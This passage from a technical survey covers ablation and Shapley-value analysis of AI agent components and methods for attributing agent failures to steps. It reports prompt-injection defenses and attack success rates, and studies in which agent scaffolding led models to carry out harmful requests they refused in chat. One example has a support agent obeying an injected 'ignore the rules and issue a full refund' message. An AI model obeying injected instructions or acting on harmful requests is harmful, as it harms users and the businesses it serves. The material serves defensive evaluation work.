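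A test of a defense against prompt injection shows what the design with fewer runs can miss. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the defense from three layers. Path confinement cuts off tool calls through which untrusted text or protected data could reach an unsafe effect. Effect verification checks that the user's request authorizes what the call would do. Boundary adaptation adjusts how the system handles calls at execution, mainly to avoid needless refusals. *PACE* tests all eight combinations of these layers on the same 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The results below are for the cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark.

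| Layers switched on | Successful attacks (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 |
| Path confinement | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Effect verification | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Path confinement, effect verification | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| Path confinement, boundary adaptation | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Effect verification, boundary adaptation | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| All three | 0.0 | 67.2 |

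A third of the attacks succeed with path confinement and effect verification both off, but none succeed when only one layer of the complete defense is off. Someone who tested only single removals might therefore conclude that none of the layers was needed. Adding one layer at a time to the undefended agent would reveal the effect of both path confinement and effect verification. These two layers are not always interchangeable, though. On another benchmark, PASB, effect verification alone stopped every attack, but path confinement alone only reduced the success rate from 41.4% to 31.0%.

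A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations, which saves money. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four components, picked so that no component's average effect could be confused with an interaction between two others. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a planned test of 16 of the 32 combinations of five extensions to a coding agent, including a permission gate and sub-agents. The test would estimate every average effect and every interaction between two extensions, assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible. That assumption is risky for safety, because three checks can all back one another up.

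### A web agent built up from a bare model

The best-known experiment of this type with safety as its outcome is from early 2025. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, wanted to know why web agents carried out harmful requests that the same model refused in chat. They used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and added parts of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, in three steps:

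- *Goal in the system prompt*: the scaffold copies the user's request into the model's standing instructions.
- *Multi-step action*: the model chooses from a fixed set of browser actions, one step at a time.
- *Event stream*: the model sees its past actions and the web pages it has visited, and its actions now take effect in a browser.

Chiang and colleagues gave each version ten harmful requests, three times each. Relying mainly on human judges, they sorted the responses into clear refusals, which ended the run; soft refusals, after which the agent acted anyway; and responses with no refusal. In the last group, they also counted workable harmful plans and completed harmful actions.

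| Version | Clear refusal (%) | No refusal (%) | Harmful plan (%) | Harmful action completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 100 | 0 | 0 | Could not act |
| + goal in system prompt | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Could not act |
| + multi-step action | 73.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | Could not act |
| + event stream (complete agent) | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Each version had only 30 trials, so the 6.7% in the second row is two trials. The trials weren't independent, because each request appeared three times, but even if they had been, none of the three steps would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The total fall, from 30 clear refusals to 16, is much too large to be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that this scaffold made GPT-4o refuse less, but weak evidence about how much each part contributed.

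Chiang and colleagues also changed the complete agent. When they removed a step that paraphrased the user's goal, clear refusals rose by 13.3 points. When they replaced the mock-up websites with real ones, clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10%. However, completed harmful actions also fell, from 33.3% to 3.3%, probably because real pages are harder to operate.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model. The closest recent test is *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight open-weight models harmful requests in four settings. The first was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, although no tools were available. In the third, the models could see the tools but were told to answer in words, and in the fourth they were told to act. The table shows refusal rates for four of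 the eight models.

| Model | Chat (%) | Agent-style prompt (%) | Tools visible (%) | Told to act (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The agent-style prompt made little difference, but visible tools lowered refusals in all eight models. Adding one component can easily change something else too, and some of this drop came from conflicting wording, because the system prompt still told the models to emit a tool call. With tools visible, Llama-3.1-8B refused 39.5% of the requests with that line and 55.1% without it.

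Gupta and colleagues also found that encouraging tool use had no consistent effect. It raised the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 49% for Mistral-7B, but lowered it from 37% to 25% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The components differ from those in the 2025 experiment, so this is not a replication. The results also seem to conflict on one point. Chiang and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a set of actions had no effect unless the goal was also in the system prompt. But they saw no failures in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, so they could have missed a modest effect.

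*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) offers some newer support for the effect of the event stream. It reports that models that work with images and text more often fail to refuse as they make more tool calls. Repeating the user's original request reduced these failures by 7.6% on average. This result does not fit well with the idea that an extra copy of the request in the system prompt weakens refusals, although the position of the copy may matter.

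The evidence on rewriting the user's goal is mixed as well. Ablations by Wu and colleagues suggest that interpreting the user's intent in detail helps defend against malicious users, but the paraphrasing step in the 2025 agent seems to have reduced refusals. In some of those cases, the step reworded the request without checking whether it was safe. So a label such as "goal interpreter" isn't enough to tell whether a component is protective.

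### The Shapley value

Another problem with the steps in the 2025 table is that a component's apparent effect depends on when it is added. Multi-step action raised the non-refusal rate by 20 percentage points when the goal was already in the system prompt, but it made no difference when Chiang and colleagues added it alone to the bare model. The rate was 0% with neither component, 6.7% with only the goal placement, 0% with only multi-step action, and 26.7% with both.

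The Shapley value settles the question of order by averaging over all the orders in which the components could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes. For two components there are only two orders:

| Order | Effect of goal placement (points) | Effect of multi-step action (points) |
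|---|---|---|
| Goal placement, then multi-step action | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Multi-step action, then goal placement | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.7 | 10.0 |

The general formula for *n* components is:

φ(*i*) = Σ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

Here *v*(*S*) is the outcome when only the components in the set *S* are present, *s* is the number of components in *S*, and the sum covers every set without component *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. With two components, this fraction is always one half.

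The two values add up to 26.7, the whole effect of the pair. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the actions within a run, lists this property with three others. The others are that components that contribute identically get equal values, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the values for each. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has all four properties.

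An engineer who added each component separately to the bare model would have measured an effect of 6.7 points for the goal placement and none for multi-step action, and might have approved multi-step action as safe. Removing each component from the pair overstates their effects. The losses are 26.7 points for the goal placement and 20 for multi-step action, a total of 46.7, but the two components together add only 26.7 points.

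The Shapley values add no data beyond the four rates. With two components, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their effects when each is added alone, which here is 6.7 points. The ranking of goal placement above multi-step action therefore depends entirely on two trials. The event stream has no Shapley value here because Chiang and colleagues added it only when the other two components were already present.

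In the AgentDojo test of PACE, path confinement and effect verification each have a Shapley value of 18.0 points out of the 37.4-point fall in successful attacks, and boundary adaptation has 1.4. Because the first two checks back each other up, switching off either one alone shows zero effect, so the Shapley values describe their contribution much better.

### Five components in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components, all of which were blocks of text in the prompt. One described the tools, while the others told the model to plan, keep track of facts (the "memory" component), reason in a fixed format, or reflect after each step. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several places. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.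 Liu also tested grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of absolute Shapley values. That share is somewhat inflated because the block describing the tools also contained the instructions for submitting an answer, so versions without that block had no proper way to finish.

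Liu uses the term "cross-component interference" for cases where adding a component lowers the score. Over ten repetitions on HotpotQA, an agent with only tool use averaged 0.233, while one with all five components averaged 0.177. Two stronger models showed no such loss. A larger Llama model scored 0.369 with only tool use and 0.372 with all five components, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 and 0.398. However, the larger Llama model scored higher, at 0.441, with just tool use and reflection.

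These scores measure task accuracy, not safety. A planning instruction that lowers accuracy might make an agent more or less likely to do harm, and we can't tell which from Liu's data. In the refund agent, the permission check could easily have a negative value when the measure is refunds paid per hour and still be the most important safeguard.

Some components helped or hurt depending on which others were present. In the first run of all 32 combinations, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. The combination of all four averaged only 0.170 over ten repetitions, so much of that gain was probably luck.

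The repeated runs contain a milder example. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, but adding it when structured reasoning was already present made almost no difference (0.215 against 0.220).

Liu warns that adding one component at a time can miss the best combination. Liu writes that on the math problems, adding any one other component to tool use made performance worse, although tool use, structured reasoning and reflection together had the highest accuracy, 43%. But Liu's own results show that adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, so a search that added one component at a time would not have stopped at tool use alone.

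### Why an additive model can fit anyway

Liu also fitted an additive model to the 32 HotpotQA scores, in which each component changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. Such a model can't represent a component that helps in one combination and hurts in another, but it still accounted for 91.6% of the variation in the scores. Adding terms for pairs of components made its predictions of unseen combinations worse.

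This is possible because the presence of tools alone accounts for 86% of the variation, as calculated from Liu's scores. The 16 versions with tools averaged 0.204, and the 16 without averaged 0.043. The reversals involve much smaller differences, so they and the random noise both fit within the few percent of variation that the additive model leaves unexplained.

The refund agent would give an even more extreme result. A model that predicted wrong refunds only from whether the refund tool was present might fit very well, since there are no refunds without it. But the shop couldn't use that model to learn whether the retry loop is safe when the order record is out of date. Liu infers from the good fit that developers can assess components independently, but that would be a mistake for rare harms that need two components at once.

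### Swapping modules instead of removing them

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model behind each part of an agent, so no part was ever missing. They divided the agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and first had a small model, Llama3-8B, run all four. They then substituted a stronger model for some or all of the modules, testing all 16 combinations of the two models. They used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement among the modules, and describe their method as the first to do this for the capabilities of language-model agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules, success on math problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The action module was credited with 44.2 percentage points of that rise and reasoning with 13.1. On operating-system tasks, reasoning got most of the credit.

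These values measure how much better Claude does each job than the small model, not how much the agent depends on that job being done. Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default model on a set of robot tasks. For the reasoning module, 91.7% of the pairs of tested models stayed in the same order. For reflection, 58.3% did, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

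Like Liu, they measured task success. For a safety study, the shop could likewise replace its judge with a weaker model and count wrong refunds.

### Parts that do not come out cleanly

Removing a component sometimes changes what the remaining ones do. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense in which separate worker agents read untrusted content and return only short, structured results. A validator checks the workers' tool calls, and if it rejects one, a sanitizer cleans the text the worker had read. On AgentDojo, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%.

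Without the validator, the attack success rate fell further, to 0.18%. The sanitizer then ran on everything instead of only when the validator triggered it, so the experiment compared constant cleaning with selective cleaning and doesn't show that the validator weakens security. Constant cleaning also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 64.36% to 50.85%. When Wen and colleagues removed both components, attacks succeeded in 2.19% of cases, which better indicates what the pair adds to the isolated workers.

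Other components can't be switched off. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) outlines an ablation of a business agent's safety layers but omits the layer that limits which data the agent can reach, because it is built into the storage system. The ablation would therefore measure the effect of every other layer only while this one is working.

Prompt length is hard to control for. To check that longer prompts did not explain the interference, Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of the same length. The padded versions scored 0.031 and 0.024, far below the real ones. They also scored below the bare agent's 0.047, so they evidently had no working tools. This control shows that the content of the components matters, but it does not rule out length as the reason extra components hurt performance. To test that, Liu would have needed to keep the tools and replace only the extra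 components with padding. The order of the components in the prompt also mattered, and with planning and tool use, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst.

### Cost and unrealistic combinations

The refund agent's hazard list has ten entries. If the shop could switch each one off, testing them one at a time with 100 replays per version would take 1,100 replays of a single conversation, and testing every combination would take 102,400.

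Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, reduces the computation needed for an agent's tools by testing a random sample of combinations and estimating the Shapley values from the results. Sampling still takes a lot of computation for agents, because the agent has to run its task again for each combination. *SkillShapley* (2026), which estimates the value of each step in an agent's written instructions, notes that most estimation methods were designed for cases where each test takes little computation. Sampling could also miss a harmful combination if only one in a thousand does harm.

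A full set of results raises a different problem, because the Shapley value gives weight to versions nobody would use. In the AgentDojo results for PACE, path confinement has a Shapley value of −31.2 points for usefulness. Nearly all of that loss comes from versions without effect verification, where adding path confinement cuts usefulness from 76.8% to 13.6%. When effect verification is on, path confinement raises usefulness by 0.6 or 1.0 points. A developer who plans to use both layers should rely on these last figures instead of the Shapley value.

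The shop can reduce both problems by using its hazard analysis to choose which combinations to test. It should test the complete agent, then the agent with each removable part switched off. It should test every combination of a group of parts only if those parts appear in the same accident. The retry loop and the out-of-date order record are one such group. Testing them takes four versions of the agent, and only the version with both is expected to produce the double refund.

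## Finding the step that caused a failure

The shop can switch the retry loop on and off over many runs to learn how often the loop leads to a double refund. That doesn't explain why the agent paid one particular customer last Tuesday. To explain that, the shop must search the log of a single run, perhaps dozens of steps long, for the step that caused the payment. Researchers call this task failure attribution. A person or a language model can attempt it by reading the log. An investigator can instead rerun the agent from partway through, which takes more work but tests the answer.

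### Reading the log

Most research on log reading uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from multi-agent systems, in which several agents take turns working on a task. It includes one log from each of 126 automatically generated systems and 58 logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system.

The benchmark asks for the agent and the step responsible for each failure. A step is a *decisive error* if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned failure into success. A run can contain several decisive errors, so the benchmark counts the earliest:

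*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which the run succeeds after a correction at step *t*

Suppose the refund agent misreads a return date at step 3, requests a refund at step 5 and tells the customer about it at step 7. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would prevent the payment, so both are decisive errors, and step 3, the earlier one, is the step that caused the failure. Step 7 is not decisive because the refund has already been paid by then.

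The definition concerns what would have happened, but human experts chose the labels by reading the logs, and nobody reran the systems to check them.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers decisive.
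- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

The first judges' best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds the right step in 19.1% of the generated logs and 4.2% of the Magentic-One logs. That is about 14% across all 184 logs, so the first judges were hardly better than chance at finding the step.

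### How far log reading has come

Newer models do better with the same prompts. In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged the logs step by step and found the labelled step in 32.0% of the generated logs and 19.0% of the Magentic-One logs. More elaborate methods have raised accuracy further.

Wang and colleagues built CHIEF, a system that turns the log into a causal graph. It divides the run into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. A language model then describes what success would have looked like for each subtask. CHIEF works backward from the end of the run, looking for subtasks whose results didn't match these descriptions, then for the agents and steps within them that went wrong. If a faulty step received bad input, CHIEF follows the links back to the step that first corrupted it. It also discards errors that the agents later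 corrected.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a system that models how errors spread. EMFA finds the step at which the failure became visible and traces the information behind it back to its sources. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, where later steps passed it on or altered it, and whether anything corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. On the generated logs, removing the search for loops cut step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

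Other researchers train models for the task. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained partly on runs with faults inserted by a program. ReCast, the system built by Jin and colleagues, uses a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. It records this activity while the model processes the log, and a small trained network uses the recordings to rank the steps.

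| Method | Generated logs, step accuracy (%) | Magentic-One logs, step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| CHIEF | 45.6 | 29.3 |
| EMFA | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The methods were tested without access to the correct answer to the task. The results come from different papers, so small gaps between them mean little. For example, ReCast's lead over EMFA on the Magentic-One logs amounts to a third of one log. The underlying model also affects the scores. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, EMFA scored 40.5% and 24.6%, while Jin and colleagues measured 39.8% and 24.1% for CHIEF, so much of EMFA's lead over CHIEF in the table may come from the models rather than the methods.

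Giving CHIEF the correct answer raised its score on the generated logs to 52.0%. On the Magentic-One logs, the highest score that Wang and colleagues report is 41.4%, for FAMAS, a method that is given the correct answer and compares many reruns of the same task. FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per log, roughly eight times as many as CHIEF.

Scores are much higher on a larger benchmark. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, so the point of failure is known in each of its 12,326 failed runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found that point in 63.6% of the test runs used by Jin and colleagues. ReCast found it in 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

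Training on similar runs can't be the only reason for the higher scores, because Luna had no such training. Random guessing also does better on that benchmark, at 25.7%, which suggests that there are fewer steps to choose from. Injected faults may also stand out more than natural ones. On TraceElephant, another benchmark, ReCast named the right step only 35.7% of the time for one system and 27.0% for another. The lower figures are a safer guide for a team investigating its own agent, because the faults in its logs weren't injected.

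A log reader can still be useful when its first answer is wrong. For the first of those TraceElephant systems, ReCast's five most suspected steps included the labelled step 78.0% of the time, and five steps are few enough to test by rerunning the agent.

### Disagreement about the right step

Some of the errors may come from the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three hired experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs without being told what to look for. They disagreed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code and blames a later step.

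In and colleagues therefore rank steps by the share of experts who marked them. They also found that when a language model is sampled several times, the range of steps it picks matches the range the experts picked. They conclude that the model scored poorly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but Luna still missed more than a third of the failures in *Who&When Pro*, where the point of failure is not a matter of opinion.

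People agree much more readily on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929 between annotators who sorted failures on a coding benchmark into categories, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run code in a sandbox, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to mistakenly attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task.

Labels can also follow a pattern that makes it easy to score well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines a small model's failures on simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. A rule that always names the last step as the cause matched the label in 88% of the airline cases and 96% of the retail cases. A method might therefore score 90% on such logs without having learned anything about causes. In the refund agent's log, this rule would select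 the closing message to the customer, which the model writes after paying the refund.

### The run as a causal model

Replay, which means changing a step and running the agent again, can check a suspected step without relying on anyone's label. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks the evidence for a step's contribution in three levels. The weakest is a sign of progress, such as a completed subgoal. Evidence that later steps used the step's output is stronger, and evidence from replay is the strongest.

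*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how to do this. It treats a run as a structural causal model, like the three-rule model of the refund agent extended over every step. The variables at step *k* are the state (everything in the context), the action the model draws at random, and the observation that comes back. At the end, an outcome function scores the run between 0 and 1.

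To test a step, the investigator restores the exact state before it, makes one change and lets the agent decide everything that follows. The investigator repeats this many times and calculates the share of bad outcomes, with a confidence interval. Shah provides five kinds of change, each testing something different in the refund agent.

| Intervention | Change at step *k* | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
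| Resample | The same model chooses again in the same state | How much the outcome depended on that choice |
| Action | The investigator sets the action | The decision, and whether later checks catch a bad one |
| Observation | The investigator replaces a tool result | The lookup tool and the order record |
| Context | The investigator edits the history | The instructions, the notes and the customer's message |
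| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | The model |

Resampling is the null intervention because it samples again without changing any component. This makes it the right baseline for the other four interventions. If the agent pays in 62% of plain resamples and in 60% of resamples with the notes deleted, the notes probably had little effect, even though comparing with the original run, in which the agent paid, would show a drop from 100% to 60%.

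### The call that pays and the step that decides

In Shah's main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, although it looks like the cause because it moves the money.

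Suppose an investigator redraws each step in turn, 50 times. The figures below are invented, but they show the pattern that Shah warns about.

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds in 50 replays | Fall from the original run (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 28 | 44 | 31 to 58 |
| Decide to refund | 31 | 38 | 26 to 52 |
| Call the refund tool | 50 | 0 | 0 to 7 |
| Write the confirmation | 50 | 0 | 0 to 7 |

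Redrawing the lookup produces the largest fall, even though the agent looks up the same order almost every time, because replaying from the lookup also redraws the decision that follows. Redrawing any step before the decision would have a similar effect, even if that step were irrelevant, so the size of the effect doesn't show which step caused the failure.

Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. This is the last step where choosing again could have prevented the failure, in this case the decision to refund. The shop can use fewer replays by starting at the last step and working backward until it finds one with a clear effect.

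The rule has some weaknesses. Many agents decide on a refund and call the tool in a single response, so their logs have one step where Shah's example has two. The step the rule selects can also depend on the number of replays. If the model abandons the refund in 2% of redraws of the tool call, 50 replays will usually show no clear effect at that step, but 5,000 would show one, and the rule would then select the call.

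More seriously, resampling can find a cause only if the agent sometimes chooses differently. If the model miscounts the days since a return the same way every time, every redraw ends in a wrong refund and no step shows an effect. The investigator then has to use another intervention, such as setting the action to the correct one.

### Failures that need two bad steps

In the version of the refund agent where a planner proposes refunds and a judge approves them, a wrong refund requires both a bad proposal and a bad approval. Shah tested this pattern on a small artificial model with three steps. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both fail, and the third step has no influence.

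Shah gives the true total effect of the steps as 1 − *q*² = 0.91, where *q* is the chance that a redrawn step fails, so *q* must be 0.3. If both steps are kept, the outcome is certain to be bad. If one is redrawn, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.3, and if both are, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The effect of redrawing one step therefore depends on whether the other is also redrawn.

| Measure | Planner's step | Judge's step | Sum |
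|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one step while the other stays bad | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Effect of one step while the other is redrawn | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The effects in the top row add up to far more than the total because each step gets credit for preventing the same failure. Those in the middle row add up to less than half the total. The problem would be worse if redrawn steps hardly ever failed. Each step would then look fully responsible while the other stayed bad, so the effects would add up to close to 2, but each would look almost irrelevant while the other was redrawn.

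The Shapley value averages the two cases and gives each step half of the total. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the irrelevant one. Its estimates summed to 0.909, compared with the true total of 0.91. The shop could also use the Shapley value to divide an effect among components.

That is a good check of the arithmetic, since the right answer was known in advance, but it isn't evidence about real agents, whose steps are less independent. To calculate a Shapley value, the program has to keep some steps fixed while redrawing earlier ones, and in a real run this can make the steps inconsistent. For example, the judge's recorded approval might refer to a refund that the redrawn planner never proposed.

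### Repair as a test of cause

Another approach is to correct a step and see whether the run then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any of the three leads to success and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

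The method found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, on benchmarks of school math, Python programming, web questions and medical browsing. On the programming problems, it repaired 41.2% of failures, while Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticizes and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3%. But Self-Refine made larger changes, so its repairs are less useful for identifying which step was at fault.

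The score does not control for luck. If a failed run has a 20% chance of succeeding when rerun, at least one of three tries will succeed 49% of the time, even if the corrections are useless. A step can therefore score 1 without having caused the failure.

On the two web benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, in place of an actual rerun. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each benchmark by hand and found that 90.9% of the predicted successes were right on one and 86.2% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the model didn't see the answer, the repair rate on one web benchmark fell by 21 points, and CausalFlow had repaired only 21.9% of failures there in the main experiment. Needing the correct answer is less of a problem for the shop, which usually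 knows by the time it investigates that it should not have paid.

### Subtracting the repairs that luck would have made

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds the missing control into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The benchmark simulates an online retailer similar to the refund agent's shop. An agent reads policies, looks up orders, pays refunds, adjusts stock and sends emails, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones to the cent.

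The diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue on its own, five times. It also does this five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

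Canale and Soulis studied 62 failed runs that averaged 66 steps. They chose runs in which the agent rarely succeeded when restarted at its first irreversible action (3.5% of the time on average). Yet when they restarted runs at random steps with the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A diagnosis with no content could therefore have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The chance of succeeding by luck also depends on where the run restarts, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the repair.

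They also cite a study of another set of failures, where unguided reruns succeeded only 6.9% of the time. Using the same allowance for reruns that succeed by chance would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two sets.

Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at +32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the models, including Haiku, ran below their highest reasoning setting. Haiku scored +47.4 at its highest setting, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes.

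A diagnosis that is off by one step can make the outcome worse. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found its email to the customer missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, after which all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which lowered the success rate from three in five with the original action to zero, a drop of 60 percentage points.

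Always choosing the last step did not work well. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to choose the last step, compared with +45.2 when it could choose any step. Agreement with other models was also an imperfect guide. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model, but came eighth in repair.

Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective repair from a root cause. Suppose an agent fails to read the policy at step 5 and therefore pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would prevent the error, but only the change at step 5 would address its origin. Correcting the amount works because the diagnosing model supplies the answer that the agent would have found in the policy, so it does not show that anything was wrong with the agent's reasoning at step 40.

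| Method | Change to the step | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay, by resampling | The same model chooses again | Failures that happen only some of the time | No effect to find if the agent always makes the same mistake |
| CausalFlow | A model writes up to three corrections | Finding a small edit that leads to success | A lucky rerun counts as a repair |
| ReplayRCA | A diagnosing model chooses one step and one action | Failures that happen nearly every time | A good repair may be far from the origin |

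Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from stopping one in progress. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs live and let each replace one action before it became irreversible. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 as an investigator and +30.6 as a supervisor. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. If the shop wants a model to approve refunds, it should test the model on live approvals rather than choose it for its incident reports.

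### What can spoil a replay

A replay repeats the agent's actions, some of which move money, so Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses stand-ins that return recorded or simulated results. A stand-in has to reproduce any behavior of the original tool that helped cause the failure. For example, if the shop replaces its payment service with a stand-in that confirms every refund immediately, the retry loop will never repeat a call and the double refund won't occur in any replay.

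The rest of the world also has to be as it was during the original run. Liu and Li point out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services can make a text log insufficient for a fair comparison. By the time the shop investigates, the warehouse may have corrected the order record that misled the agent. Canale and Soulis could restore each state exactly and check that every earlier observation was byte-for-byte identical, because their retailer was simulated. The shop would need to save a snapshot of its records for each run.

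The outputs of models served over the internet also vary between identical requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rounding differs slightly when the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. If the provider changes the model after the failure, a replay tests a different component from the one that failed. An investigator who runs an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping the old version.

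Scoring errors can lead the analysis to blame the wrong step. Suppose a language model scores the replays and misses one wrong refund in ten. Redrawing the closing message would then appear to prevent 10% of wrong refunds, even though the shop had already paid them. With enough replays, the interval around this false effect would exclude zero, and the point-of-commitment rule would select the closing message. Shah recommends outcome rules that don't depend on a model's judgment, and the shop can use one by counting payments in the log of its test copy.

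The compute required limits all of these methods. Redrawing each of 66 steps 50 times takes 3,300 partial runs for one failure. A log reader's shortlist can considerably reduce the number of runs, as long as the investigator also tests a few steps not on it.

There is little evidence so far about how well replay works on agents in real use. Shah checked the method against artificial models with known causes. Canale and Soulis used one simulated retailer, and 41 of their 62 failures came from a single model.

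### From a step to a component

A step is an event in one run, so after finding it, the shop still needs to know which component to change. In a multi-agent system, log readers can partly answer this by naming an agent, which they do more accurately than naming a step. EMFA, for instance, found the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One logs. But each agent has its own model, instructions and tools, so the shop would have to work out which of these to change.

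To narrow this down, the investigator can return to the selected step and change one component at a time. Suppose the shop does this for the refund decision in Shah's example, again with invented figures.

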